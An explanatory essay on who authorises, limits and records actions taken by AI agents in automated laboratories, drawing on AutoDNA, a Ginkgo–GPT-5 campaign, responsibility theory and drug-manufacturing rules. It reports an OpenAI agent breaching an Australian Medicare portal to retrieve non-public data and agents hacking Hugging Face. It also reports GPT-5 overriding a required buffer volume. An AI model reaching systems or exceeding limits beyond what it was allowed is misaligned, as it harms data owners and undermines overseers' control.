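# Accountability for AI-driven scientific actions: who authorised them, what limits applied, and what happened

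## What counts as an AI-driven scientific action, and the three questions about it

An AI-driven scientific action is a step in an experiment that an AI agent selects and a laboratory machine carries out, such as warming a tube or repeating a measurement at a lower concentration. An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that is given a goal and a set of tools and chooses its own steps. Laboratories have used robots for decades, but until recently people nearly always decided what the robots would do. Some laboratories now leave some of those decisions to software, which may run overnight with nobody in the room. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* describes one of them, the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, where robots bake and scan powders to make new materials while an agent interprets the results and proposes the next round. If a rack jams at night,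 an alert wakes a graduate student, who tries to fix the problem remotely.

An institution that lets an AI agent choose experimental steps will eventually have to explain one that no member of its staff chose, perhaps because the step spoiled a sample or because another group cannot repeat the result. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?*, an August 2026 essay on the elmerdata.ai blog, sets out the three questions the institution then faces: "who authorised the action, what limits applied, and what actually happened". The Model Hardware Standard, a specification from the AI company Anthropic for connecting agents to instruments, prompted the essay, but the questions apply to any laboratory that lets an agent choose.

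### From a typed request to the next experiment

AutoDNA, an automated molecular biology laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, is a convenient example because its builders documented each stage. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering*, describe six agents with separate jobs that communicate in ordinary language. A user types a request, such as one for a test that detects a particular genetic sequence in a sample. A planning agent drafts procedures and discards any that need reagents the laboratory does not have. If the task requires it, another agent helps by searching the literature. The plan for the genetic test had three steps: mix the reagents, keep them warm, and measure the fluorescence.

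A programming agent then translates the plan into code. For each instrument it has a few commands, all described in plain language. A thermal cycler, a machine that holds tubes at programmed temperatures, has one command to set the temperature and another to start. A driver is software that turns a general command into one that a particular instrument can carry out. The agent produced instructions that the robotic arm, the pipettes and the other machines could run, but it produced only abstract pseudocode when Wu and colleagues withheld the instrument descriptions. Another agent schedules the code for when the instruments are free, runs it, checks the results and reports to the planner, which decides whether to try again.

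That last decision turns a single experiment into a campaign, a series of experiments run towards one objective under one set of approved conditions. In one AutoDNA campaign, the objective was to build DNA strands with an enzyme at the highest yield and in the shortest time. The agents tried two washing buffers and kept the better one. The yield was still too low, so they added a surfactant and raised the concentrations of the enzyme and some other ingredients, which took the yield above 98%. They then shortened the reaction, the yield fell, and they stopped. No person had listed the surfactant as something to try. A laboratory where software selects experiments, machines run them and the results guide the next selection is called a self-driving laboratory.

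### How an agent differs from older automation

*Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories* recounts that laboratory automation entered biomedical research on a large scale through drug screening, where robotic workcells tested large libraries of compounds. Fixed automation like this can still react to events, for example by repeating a reading that falls below a threshold or skipping an empty well. But a person wrote each of these rules into the script before the run, so anyone who wonders why the machine repeated a reading can find the line and ask its writer.

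An agent chooses its actions during the run. In AutoDNA's genetic test, the programming agent inferred that the tubes should be closed while they were warm and added a command to cap them. When two users' experiments needed the same heater, the agents rewrote one procedure to use a thermal cycler, which can also hold a steady temperature. An experienced technician might well have made both choices, but nobody wrote them down beforehand, so they have no author who can explain them. People had only made an earlier decision, called a delegation, to let the agent make choices of that kind without asking.

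This contrast makes the boundary look newer and clearer than it is. Long before anyone connected a language model to a laboratory, a "robot scientist" named Adam generated hypotheses about yeast metabolism and tested them with its own equipment. Its makers first described its design in 2004. In many later systems, people fixed the variables and their ranges, and an algorithm picked values within them. Wu and colleagues present AutoDNA as a departure because its agents also choose which variables to explore. It is therefore more useful to know which choices a person could have read in a file before the run began than whether a laboratory is called "autonomous".

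### Two runs, and what people did in them

In February 2026 OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company with a robotic laboratory in Boston, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5 model had designed tens of thousands of experiments in making protein without living cells. The method combines cell extract and DNA with a long list of chemicals. The aim was to minimise the cost per gram of protein. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, describes the cycle. GPT-5 designed plates of 384 small wells, each plate with 78 different mixtures in four copies. A program checked every design. Robots then prepared and incubated the plate and measured how brightly the protein glowed, and GPT-5 received the results for the next round. After six rounds over six months, the best mixture cost $422 per gram of protein, compared with $698 for the best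 previously published.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers protein synthesis cost* reports more than 36,000 reactions in total. Smith and colleagues also give 36,000 mixtures, on over 580 plates, in their discussion, but their results report 29,527 mixtures on 480 plates, and the figures for the six rounds add up to 28,008. Follow-up plates may explain part of the gap. The discrepancy matters little for the science, but an outsider would need the underlying records to find out how many experiments took place.

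GPT-5 chose the mixtures, but people did much of the other work. Ginkgo's staff wrote all the protocols for the machines, and they prepared and loaded the reagents. In its notes, GPT-5 criticised the variation between copies of the same mixture, and staff responded by diluting some stock solutions and reformulating others so that the robots could dispense them accurately. They also bought ingredients that GPT-5 had proposed. After the third round they changed the DNA template and improved the cell extract, and for the fourth they gave the model internet access and the paper reporting the existing record. Performance then jumped, which Smith and colleagues attribute to the combination of these changes. The $422 figure comes from reactions in 2-millilitre tubes, a format the team used when re-testing by hand. Buntz (2026), in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*, therefore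 cautions against giving the AI sole credit for the gains.

However, the people did not pick the plates one at a time. In the first three rounds, a second language model scored the valid designs. The team used no score in the next two rounds, and in the last round it graded GPT-5's reasoning against a rubric written by human experts.

AutoDNA's most complex demonstration was writing digital information into DNA and reading it back. Wu and colleagues report that the run took 162.9 hours, 25 instruments and 9,365 hardware steps, and that people intervened only to replenish reagents. *Nature* published a later version of the work on 4 November 2026, with a run of 11,382 hardware operations, according to 江庆龄 (2026), in *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世*, a report for *China Science Daily*. These totals are a better measure of how long the runs were than of how many choices the agents made. In the 2025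 account, each call to an instrument command counts as one step, and for the writing stage the agents retrieved a synthesis procedure they had generated in earlier experiments.

*Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026), drawing on the *Nature* paper, adds that people also built and configured the laboratory, prepared its reagents, dealt with a few equipment failures and interpreted some of the results. It also cites the synthetic biologist Julius Lucks, who doubts whether AutoDNA has enough human oversight. Ginkgo's robots ran far more experiments than AutoDNA did, but in Ginkgo's project GPT-5 could vary only the recipe inside a procedure that people had written, whereas AutoDNA's agents wrote procedures and chose instruments.

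### What a complete answer contains

To say who authorised an action, an institution has to name a person and state what that person consented to. An approval is an identified person's consent to a plan or an action before it runs. A permission is a machine-readable rule stating which actions an agent may take. Software may let an action through because a permission allows it, even if nobody entitled to decide has agreed to it. In the Ginkgo campaign the checking program accepted or rejected plates automatically, so a full account of who authorised any one plate would have to name whoever approved the checks, the list of reagents and the campaign itself. It would also have to state what they consented to, including the volumes, the number of plates and the point at which GPT-5 or the software had to stop and ask. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* adds a practical test of whether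 the names exist before the run starts.

The second answer has to describe the limits in force at that moment, because limits change during a campaign. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* quotes OpenAI's Joy Jiao as saying that when GPT-5 had new reagents, "it tried to squeeze in as many as it possibly could". Smith and colleagues report that on one plate the model overrode the required 2 microlitres of base buffer to make room for other reagents, and the reactions exceeded the specified total volume of 20 microlitres. The team then updated the check so that the error could not recur. An investigator who later compared that plate with the updated check might conclude that the software had malfunctioned, when the earlier check had a gap. The record therefore needs the version of each rule and the time it took effect.

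Limits also protect different things, and a laboratory needs four kinds:

- An equipment limit protects the machine or the people near it. A maximum laser power on a microscope is an example.
- A resource limit bounds what the agent may use up. A laboratory might allow two fresh plates for repeat runs and forbid any use of a sample that it cannot replace.
- A method limit bounds how far the agent may change the approved experimental design during a campaign. Smith and colleagues fixed the controls and the number of copies of each mixture, and left much of the recipe open.
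- A hazard limit bounds which substances, organisms or reactions the agent may use at all, for example by prohibiting the combination of two chemicals that react violently.

An action can respect one limit and breach another. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* points out that a machine can stay inside its operating range while an agent uses up a unique sample or alters a comparison group. Even a command labelled "read" can do damage if the measurement consumes material. AutoDNA's switch from the heater to the thermal cycler required nothing unusual of either machine, but it stayed within the method only if the person who approved the procedure didn't mind which instrument did the heating. Turner similarly distinguishes operational safety from biosecurity. Equipment can run without a fault and still make something that nobody should make.

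An account of what happened has to cover physical events as well as commands. AutoDNA's programming agent once left out a step that transferred reagents, then found and corrected the mistake. If it had not, the thermal cycler and the fluorescence reader would have processed empty wells, and a list of commands could still have shown every command as complete. Ordinary delays can also make events differ from the plan. Smith and colleagues intended to incubate most of their reactions for 20 hours, but some incubated for up to 30 when the laboratory was busy. The team gave GPT-5 the actual times only from the fourth round onwards.

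An action log is a time-ordered record of requests, refusals, commands and results, which an investigator can use to follow a run from beginning to end. Provenance is the recorded history linking a result to the people, agents, samples, settings and steps that produced it, so a reader can trace a number in a paper back to the well. The agent's own account cannot replace either record. GPT-5 wrote readable notebook entries about its data and hypotheses, but all its information about the wells came from people and instruments.

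Accountability is the obligation of an identified person or institution to explain an action to someone entitled to judge it and impose consequences. Causal responsibility means having brought about an outcome. Software can be causally responsible, as when GPT-5 converted units incorrectly and produced a plate whose wells contained only glucose and ribose. Legal liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or bear a penalty, and it can fall on a party that did not make the mistake.

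## Why an institution must be able to answer

Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, gave a widely used definition of accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum may be a parliament or a court, though for a laboratory it is more often a safety committee, a funder or a journal. Under this definition, a scientist who publishes a frank account of a spoiled run is accountable only if somebody is entitled to question her and act on the answers.

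Ross King, whose team built the robot scientist Adam, rejects the idea that an AI agent could play even part of the actor's role. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) points out that nobody can dismiss an AI system, take away its professional licence or imprison it, and that it cannot compensate anyone it harms. An agent can explain itself on request, but its explanations are weak evidence because a language model can give a persuasive account that does not reflect how it reached a conclusion. A laboratory can retrain an agent or switch it off after a mistake, which may prevent the next one, but a person has to decide to do so, and a forum can ask that person to explain any delay.

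### How responsibility gets lost

People have to answer for what an AI agent does, and usually many people are involved. *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, explains why this makes accountability difficult, using the phrase "the problem of many hands" from earlier work on public officials. When many people contribute to a piece of software, there may be no single person who both caused a harm and was clearly at fault, so nobody takes responsibility. One of her cases is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s after programming errors, poor design and inadequate testing.

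More people have a part in each experiment in a self-driving laboratory. Several groups contributed to GPT-5's faulty plate of glucose and ribose. OpenAI had trained the model, and other people had decided what to ask of it and which checks its designs must pass. Ginkgo's staff had written the protocols and loaded the reagents. Each group could fairly blame another, which hardly matters when the loss is one plate but would matter a great deal after a fire.

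Andreas Matthias argues in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that we normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because they can know and control what it will do. If a machine learns as it operates, neither may be able to predict its behaviour, so blaming either would be unfair. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines or accept that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot cover some of what they do.

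The surfactant that AutoDNA's agents added looks like an example of a responsibility gap. The people who stocked the laboratory could not have predicted that choice, but they had some control over the range of choices because they decided which reagents the agents could use. Whether there is a gap depends on whether that control is enough to make someone responsible. It often will be in a well-run laboratory, where a person can know what the agents might choose and refuse to delegate the decision to them. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) similarly argues that most questions of liability would fit current practice, because AI scientists would work under oversight inside established institutions, provided it is always clear which human or AI scientist took each action, and why. It leaves open whether existing arrangements could cope with the volume of work that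 agents may produce.

People can also hold the wrong person responsible. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues that the human operator nearest to an automated system can take the blame for what it did, despite having had little control over it. She calls this a "moral crumple zone" because it protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Her cases include the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009, when the autopilot disconnected and the pilots had only minutes to make sense of a confusing situation.

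The graduate student whom the A-Lab alerts when a rack jams at night could end up in the same position. If the student restarts the robots remotely and a furnace then ruins a batch, the restart command is the easiest human act to find because it is the last one in the log. The agent's choice of recipe and the decision to leave the room empty overnight came earlier and may have mattered more, but an investigator will miss them unless the laboratory recorded who made them.

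### Removing one answer at a time

An example can test the claim that an institution needs all three answers. Suppose an agent working overnight uses the last of an irreplaceable tissue sample for repeat measurements, and the head of the laboratory has to find out whether anyone did wrong.

If nobody can say who authorised the run, the head may still learn that the agent made the two repeats the limits allowed, so the limits were at fault. But the head cannot find out why anybody thought two repeats were safe, or whether that person knew how little tissue remained and was entitled to risk it.

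If the limits are missing from the record, the head knows only who approved the run and that the agent used up the tissue. The approver may have forbidden this and the software failed to stop it, in which case whoever maintains the software must explain the failure, or the approver may never have thought of it. Nobody can now tell which happened, and the approver has an obvious interest in remembering that they forbade it.

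Without an account of what happened, the head knows only that a named person approved the run and forbade using the last of the tissue, and that the tissue is gone. The agent may have ignored the prohibition, a robot may have dropped the tube, or a technician may have thrown it away the previous afternoon.

The test supports the claim for judging conduct, but it does not show that every forum needs every answer. A scientist at another university who wants to repeat the measurement needs to know what happened to the sample, but not who approved the run.

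Scientific publishing has mostly served that second kind of reader. Many journals use CRediT, a standard list of contributor roles such as writing and analysis, to describe who did what on a paper. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) warns that these roles may not capture who authorised consequential research decisions. An institution that relied on the author list would therefore know who contributed but might still be unable to answer the first question.

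### Deciding who answers before the run

King proposes that every autonomous scientific system should have a "responsibility map", which the institution draws up before deployment. The map specifies:

- who may authorise each class of experiment;
- who monitors the work;
- who can suspend the system;
- who verifies the conclusions;
- who investigates failures;
- who reports incidents;
- who is legally and ethically accountable.

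The more autonomous the system and the less reversible its actions, the clearer King wants the allocation to be.

This is a good remedy for the problem of many hands, because the institution assigns duties before anyone has a reason to avoid them. It does less about the crumple zone, since a laboratory could complete the map by naming the on-call student in most of the entries. King recognises this danger and requires that a human overseer have enough information, time, authority and competence to intervene, because a nominal approver creates only an illusion of accountability. The map also mainly records who is responsible. King would add tamper-resistant logs so that competent investigators can reconstruct what the system did. The limits still need their own record, because the name of the person who may authorise a class of experiment doesn't show what that person allowed on a particular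 night.

An accountability map drawn up by one institution covers only that institution. In *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science*, a two-year plan for connecting automated laboratories, Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026) observe that accountability becomes diffuse when agents act across institutions. Questions of liability and intellectual property arise as soon as an agent at one institution drives an instrument at another. For example, a university's agent might send an experiment to a commercial laboratory that hires out its robots. The university knows what its scientist delegated, while the company knows the limits on its machines and has the log. Each may be able to answer only its own part of the questions about who authorised the experiment, what limits applied and what happened.

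The agent also needs credentials to act for the scientist at the other site. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues warn against broad, long-lived credentials and describe systems that issue authority for a single call. That would help show whom an agent acted for. Their plan lists agent identity and governance across institutions as a new milestone for its second year, so the field has yet to build this.

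### The Medicare statistics portal

A breach of an Australian government website in June 2026 shows what happens when a forum starts to ask questions. An internal OpenAI agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, was assigned to research public spending on health. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) gives a timeline that draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released through the Australian parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health body. It then entered the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal for figures on the country's public health insurance, and retrieved both public and non-public data. It did so at around 4 to 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States, so accounts give both dates. OpenAI later said it had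 found no evidence that the agent accessed patient-level records.

OpenAI learned of the breach in August. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, in The Straits Times, reports that the company found it while reviewing training incidents, after news that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's security team had documented the episode by 12 August. On 10 September, 29 days later, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public. Staff there noticed the email the following afternoon. The Prime Minister's office heard of it nine days after OpenAI sent it. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese then made the breach public, as *OpenAI breached Australian government site in June, PM Albanese reveals* (Zimmermann, 2026) reported on 23 September.

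A parliamentary committee on AI questioned Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, in Sydney on 6 October. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports his explanation that the company delayed contacting anyone because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. He now thought it better to notify people even with partial information. When the committee asked why OpenAI had not gone straight to ministers, Kwon replied that staff had treated the matter as a technical one and looked for technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. He agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI had not emailed.

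This case fits every part of Bovens's definition. The committee was the forum, and its chair, Jo Briskey, called the incident "utterly unacceptable". OpenAI was the actor, and it sent an executive to explain and apologise for something no executive had chosen. The consequences are not yet settled, as the government has been considering whether the breach violated Australian law and whether to require companies to report such incidents. OpenAI said it would support a reporting requirement.

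The company did less well on the three questions. Its records were good enough to establish in August what had happened in June, which is more than many institutions could manage, but they were of little use until someone looked at them. OpenAI has since begun to monitor models in real time during tests, and Kwon said this had allowed it to alert the government of New South Wales to another breach within 48 hours. The Medicare notice had taken 12 weeks. When Kwon addressed limits, he said the agent had done something nobody intended, which does not give an investigator a limit to check. He answered the question of authority for the company as a whole, but a laboratory examining its own run would want to know who had let an agent with fewer safeguards reach outside systems, and on what conditions.

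King's map includes an entry for whoever reports incidents, which might have saved some of the 29 days. Kwon told the committee that OpenAI had been trying to come up with a standard for its voluntary disclosures. In its early advice to the Prime Minister, the committee went further and recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents (Xinhua, *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies*, 2026). Its reason is clear, as the forum learned of this breach only because the actor chose to mention it.

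### Should whoever starts the run answer for everything?

A sceptic could say that the matter is simple, because a scientist who starts a run with an agent is using a tool, and people answer for the tools they use. Many researchers hold something close to this view. *Shaping the Digital Future of ErUM Research* (2026) reports on discussions among scientists who study the universe and matter (ErUM is the German abbreviation). They widely agreed with a line from one presentation, "Machines cannot relieve humans of their responsibility," and concluded that the user of an AI system remains responsible for checking its output.

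*Researchers’ perceptions of automating scientific research* (Douglas, 2025) found a similar attitude at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Douglas interviewed 18 researchers between November 2022 and May 2023, choosing people who used or built automation and asking them to suggest others. He analysed 16 of the interviews and excluded two as irrelevant. Five researchers said that automation does not change their responsibilities. One, who used software to design physical objects, said that people still take "full responsibility" for whether the final design works.

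This support is weaker than it looks. Four of the five interviewees worked on computational design or conservation decisions, and only one, a synthetic biologist, used laboratory robots. The interviews also took place before the participants had much experience of large language models. A materials scientist did name one change, saying that researchers now had to build safety protocols into the automated system. Douglas describes a laboratory robot as a machine that follows the researcher's protocol unless something goes wrong. It is reasonable for researchers to answer for every step of a protocol they have written, but AutoDNA's agents write the protocol themselves.

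King calls it "too simple" to hold whoever presses the final button responsible for everything. The model's developer may know of a flaw that the user cannot see, and an institution may permit a system without providing proper oversight. In his view, responsibility should depend on control over the action, knowledge of the risk or a reasonable chance of foreseeing it, the capacity to prevent harm, and the duties formally assigned to each party. By these criteria, a scientist who alone wrote the permissions, approved the campaign and started the run would be responsible for nearly all of it, and the sceptic would be right about that laboratory. A technician who started a campaign that others had designed would be responsible for much less.

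An advantage of blaming whoever started the AI's work is that there is always someone to name. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) suggests that standards should specify which human is responsible for verifying each AI contribution, which would divide the burden while still naming someone. But each named person also needs to know what limits applied and what happened, or she will have to accept blame for something she cannot explain.

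### Does explanation protect bad habits?

The other objection comes from people who expect agents to do better science than we do now. They might say that if every unusual step needs a justification, laboratories will permit only the steps they already know how to justify. An automation engineer told Douglas that many scientists still object to high-throughput robotics on the grounds that the experimenter does not understand what is going on, even though plenty of good science starts without a predicted result. King adds that researchers may favour familiar methods because they trained in them, and that requiring approval for every machine action may slow science without making it more reliable. He cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), in which people working with an AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. Where the AI was already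 better than the person, human involvement often made the results worse.

These are good reasons not to make a person approve each pipetting step or explain why each choice should work, but an institution can answer the three questions without requiring either. AutoDNA's operators could say who had let the agents change the reaction mixture, which ingredients were available and what happened to the yield, without knowing why a surfactant should help. An approver can consent to a whole campaign and let the agent make its own choices within it.

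The objection is stronger against limits on an agent's methods. A cautious committee can confine an agent to the procedure the group has always used, and the theory of accountability does not rule this out. King would let autonomy depend on demonstrated performance, uncertainty, reversibility and the consequences of error. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues similarly want institutions to grant more autonomy only as auditable evidence of reliability accumulates. Under either approach, a laboratory that wants to loosen its limits needs a good record of what its agents did under the existing ones.

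## What existing rules require of approvals and records

The law already requires some laboratories to record who approved their work and how anyone later altered the data. A company that tests whether a drug is safe, or makes it for sale, must be able to show these records to an inspector. A university group that makes battery materials usually has no comparable duty. Regulators wrote most of these rules assuming that a person decides each change, so it isn't always clear what they require when an AI agent decides one.

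An example makes the rules easier to compare. A company is testing whether a drug candidate poisons liver cells, and the approved plan is to expose the cells to the drug for 24 hours. At 3 a.m. the AI agent running the test finds that the cells are dying faster than expected. It ends the exposure after 20 hours, and nobody learns of this until morning.

### Electronic records and signatures

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets its standards for electronic records in Part 11 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations (21 CFR Part 11). According to the scope clause in Part 11 Solutions' *21 CFR Part 11 Regulation*, Part 11 covers electronic records that the agency's other regulations require. It sets the conditions under which the FDA will trust those records but does not itself require them. It therefore does not apply to a university group that is not required to keep or submit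 records under FDA regulations.

The main controls are in section 11.10, which eCFR's *Controls for closed systems* gives as it stood on 5 June 2026. A closed system is one in which the people responsible for the records also control who has access. A company with such a system must have, among other things:

- authority checks, so that only authorised individuals can use the system, sign a record or "perform the operation at hand";
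- audit trails, in which the computer records the date and time of operator entries and actions that create, modify or delete a record;
- device checks, where appropriate, on whether data or an instruction came from a valid source;
- written policies that hold individuals accountable for actions initiated under their electronic signatures.

A change to a record must not hide what the record showed before. Section 11.50 also requires a signed record to include the signer's printed name, the date and time of signing, and the meaning of the signature, such as review, approval, responsibility or authorship. Without the meaning, an investigator could not tell whether a scientist who signed an agent's plan had approved it or only checked the arithmetic.

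If the exposure time of the liver cells is part of a required record, the company would have to keep the original figure and log when it changed, but section 11.10 does not require the log to give a reason for the change. If the agent works through the account of the scientist who started the run, the audit trail will show that she shortened the exposure at 3 a.m., although the agent did it while she was asleep. The company could give the agent its own account, but section 11.10 refers to authorised "individuals" and has no category for software that makes decisions, so the company would have to decide whose authority that account carries.

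The FDA uses discretion in enforcing some Part 11 provisions on validation, audit trails, retention and copying, but this discretion does not extend to the underlying regulations, according to IntuitionLabs' *21 CFR Part 11* (2025), a software vendor's guide. A company must therefore still keep any record that another rule requires. Part 11 also does not specify how to secure an audit trail. Tamper-evident logs are one way to do so.

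### Good laboratory practice

Good laboratory practice is a quality system for safety studies. According to the scope section in the eCFR, the FDA's version (21 CFR Part 58) applies to studies without human subjects, called nonclinical studies, that support an application for a research or marketing permit. Its definitions exclude basic exploratory studies of whether a substance has any potential use. The rule would not cover Ginkgo's search for a cheaper protein recipe, but it would cover the liver-cell test if the company meant to submit the results.

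Section 58.33, reproduced by LegalFix, makes one director the "single point of study control" for each study, with overall responsibility for its technical conduct and for interpreting and reporting the results. The director's duties, listed in FindLaw's *Study director*, include making sure that staff follow the approved protocol, record data accurately and note any unforeseen circumstances that may affect the study. Having one director is an old and fairly blunt solution to the problem of many hands, since an inspector knows from the start whom to question even if dozens of people contribute.

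The protocol is a written plan that states the objectives and all the methods. The US Environmental Protection Agency has the same requirement for chemical safety studies, in eCFR's *Protocol for and Conduct of A Study*. Under section 58.120 of the FDA's rule, the study director must document any change to the protocol, give the reason, sign and date it, and keep it with the protocol. Under section 58.130, when someone changes a data entry in an automated system, the record must preserve the original and show the reason, the date and the individual responsible, which is more than Part 11 requires.

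The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) principles of good laboratory practice allow countries to accept each other's safety data. They require a single study director and an approved plan. The director must justify any intended change to the plan after the study has begun, called an amendment, and approve it with a dated signature. If there is an unintended departure from the plan, called a deviation, the director or a principal investigator must explain and acknowledge it afterwards.

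The agent's shorter exposure fits neither definition well. The agent chose it deliberately, but no person intended it and the study director signed nothing. An inspector would probably call it a deviation, because the director found out only in the morning. The director would then have to explain it and judge whether 20 hours of exposure is still enough to answer the study's question. One such night would be manageable, but if it happened every night, the inspector might reasonably doubt that anybody was in control of the study.

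The director could avoid this by writing the choice into the protocol, which might state that the exposure will last 18 to 24 hours and will end early if fewer than half of the cells remain alive. The agent would then be following the protocol when it stopped at 20 hours, and the director's signature would cover both the range and the decision to let an agent choose within it.

This only works for choices that someone can describe beforehand. An instruction to find the best exposure time would hardly count as stating all the methods. In a regulated study, adding a surfactant, as AutoDNA's agents did, would have needed a protocol amendment. Changing an injection limit, as happened during a chemistry campaign in Toronto, would also have needed one if the limit was written into the protocol. Good laboratory practice would therefore slow an agent down most when it tried something new. That delay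 is reasonable for a study on which a regulator will rely before people take a drug, and most early research avoids it because the rules exclude exploratory work.

### Medicines manufacturing

In *Purolea Cosmetics Lab*, a warning letter of 2 April 2026, the FDA applied an existing manufacturing rule to a drug manufacturer in Livonia, Michigan, that relied on AI agents. The company had told investigators that it used agents to create product specifications, procedures and production records to comply with FDA requirements. The FDA replied that the company had to review those documents and had violated 21 CFR 211.22(c) by not doing so. That rule requires a quality control unit to approve or reject procedures and specifications. The law firm AGG quotes the letter's passage on AI in its commentary *Won't Get Fooled Again*.

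The FDA did this under existing law, and the company could not shift the duty onto its software. Purolea's agents wrote documents, which a person can read before anyone acts on them, but when an agent changes a setting overnight, nobody can review the change before it takes effect.

The European Commission's *Annex 11* (2011) gives guidance on applying good manufacturing practice to computerised systems. Under it, manufacturers use a risk assessment to consider whether to build in an audit trail. In July 2025 the Commission and the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), a network of medicines inspectorates, proposed a stricter replacement.

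Under that draft of PIC/S's *Annex 11*, every user must have a personal account, and sharing one counts as a violation of data integrity unless the account is read-only. The audit trail must show who made each change, when they made it, and the old and new values, and the system must prompt the user for a reason. Nobody may edit the trail. Someone not directly involved in the work reviews the trail, normally before the manufacturer releases the batch. According to the draft, checking every entry may be ineffective, so reviewers should concentrate on the changes that carry the most risk.

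These provisions would cover most questions about a change that a person made. They may not cover an agent's changes, because the draft requires systems to log "all manual user interactions". An agent that shortens an exposure does nothing manual, and it may not be a user. A manufacturer could satisfy that wording by logging everything its staff typed and omitting the agent's decision. The glossary is broader, defining an audit trail as a record from which someone can reconstruct the events that created, changed or deleted an electronic record. A small edit to the final text would remove the ambiguity.

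The companion draft, PIC/S's *Annex 22*, covers AI models that have learned from data and that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. In these critical applications, manufacturers should use only models that are both static, meaning they do not keep learning during use, and deterministic, meaning they always give the same output for the same input. The draft explicitly excludes generative AI and large language models from these applications. A language-model agent could therefore not end an exposure early in a test that decides whether a batch is fit for patients. It could help with less critical work if qualified staff were responsible for checking that its outputs were suitable.

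The exclusion makes sense because the draft relies heavily on testing before use, and a good test result is less reassuring if the model may later answer the same input differently. A manufacturer has to describe the model's task and the inputs it will meet, and set a standard at least as high as the performance of the process the model replaces. It then has to test the model on data not used in training.

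A model that passes its tests can still fail in settings where its makers did not test it. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a tool that proposed risk ratings for departures from procedure, which a quality team approved. The tool had learned from a factory making sterile products. At a packaging site, it did not find familiar words such as "sterile" and rated every event medium or low, although some deserved a high rating. The team approved every rating because each looked reasonable, and reviewers found the error only when they compared several months of ratings. The company now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site on which it was not trained.

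Under draft Annex 22, if a manufacturer tests a model less thoroughly because a person makes the final decision, it must define that person's responsibility, monitor how consistently they perform and keep records of the review. Depending on the risk, the person may have to check every output.

Neither annex is settled. Bhandari wrote on 4 November 2026 that Annex 22 was still a consultation draft and had attracted about 1,300 comments. Paris (2026), in *European GMP Regulations*, reports from an April conference that many respondents did not want the guidance to prohibit particular technologies and preferred rules based on the risk of each use. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), whose inspectors are helping to draft the text, responded with a workshop on 30 June and 1 July. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* lists the questions for the experts, including how the annex could accommodate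 adaptive and probabilistic models, and whether for some critical decisions no combination of software guardrails and human oversight would be enough.

Inspectors can easily check compliance with a ban on a type of model, but a ban also rules out uses in which an independent check would catch any harmful output. A risk-based rule would allow those uses if manufacturers could prove that the check works. The final annex may therefore be more permissive than the draft. According to GMP Compliance's *New EMA GMP Guidelines in the next three Years*, the inspectors plan to give the Commission a final text of Annex 22 by the end of 2026. Annex 11 is not among the documents due by then, and in April its drafters still had to examine about 2,900 comments. GMP Publishing's *EMA* lists most deadlines in the inspectors' plan as the end of 2028, so the 2011 guidance may apply for some time.

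### University research

Most university experiments fall outside these rules, but some need a committee's approval because they are hazardous or involve animals. In the United States, the April 2024 guidelines of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) require any institution that receives NIH money for work with recombinant or synthetic DNA to have a biosafety committee. The committee must approve some experiments before they start, and the principal investigator (the scientist in charge) may not change these experiments until the committee approves the change. The investigator must also report significant problems, violations and accidents.

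Federal rules for animal research similarly require a committee to review what scientists propose to do to the animals and to approve any significant change before they make it. An agent would need the committee's approval before raising a dose in mice to a level likely to cause more pain, even if the higher dose made scientific sense.

These approvals identify a responsible investigator and a committee and set clear hazard limits, but they do not establish who authorised most individual steps. If the liver cells in the example carried recombinant DNA, the committee would have considered the DNA, the host cells and the level of containment. A four-hour change in incubation time would rarely concern it, so the investigator would not need to ask about the change and the committee's files would not record it. The files would also show little about a run that caused no accident. A materials laboratory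 such as the A-Lab, which uses neither animals nor engineered organisms, would have no such file.

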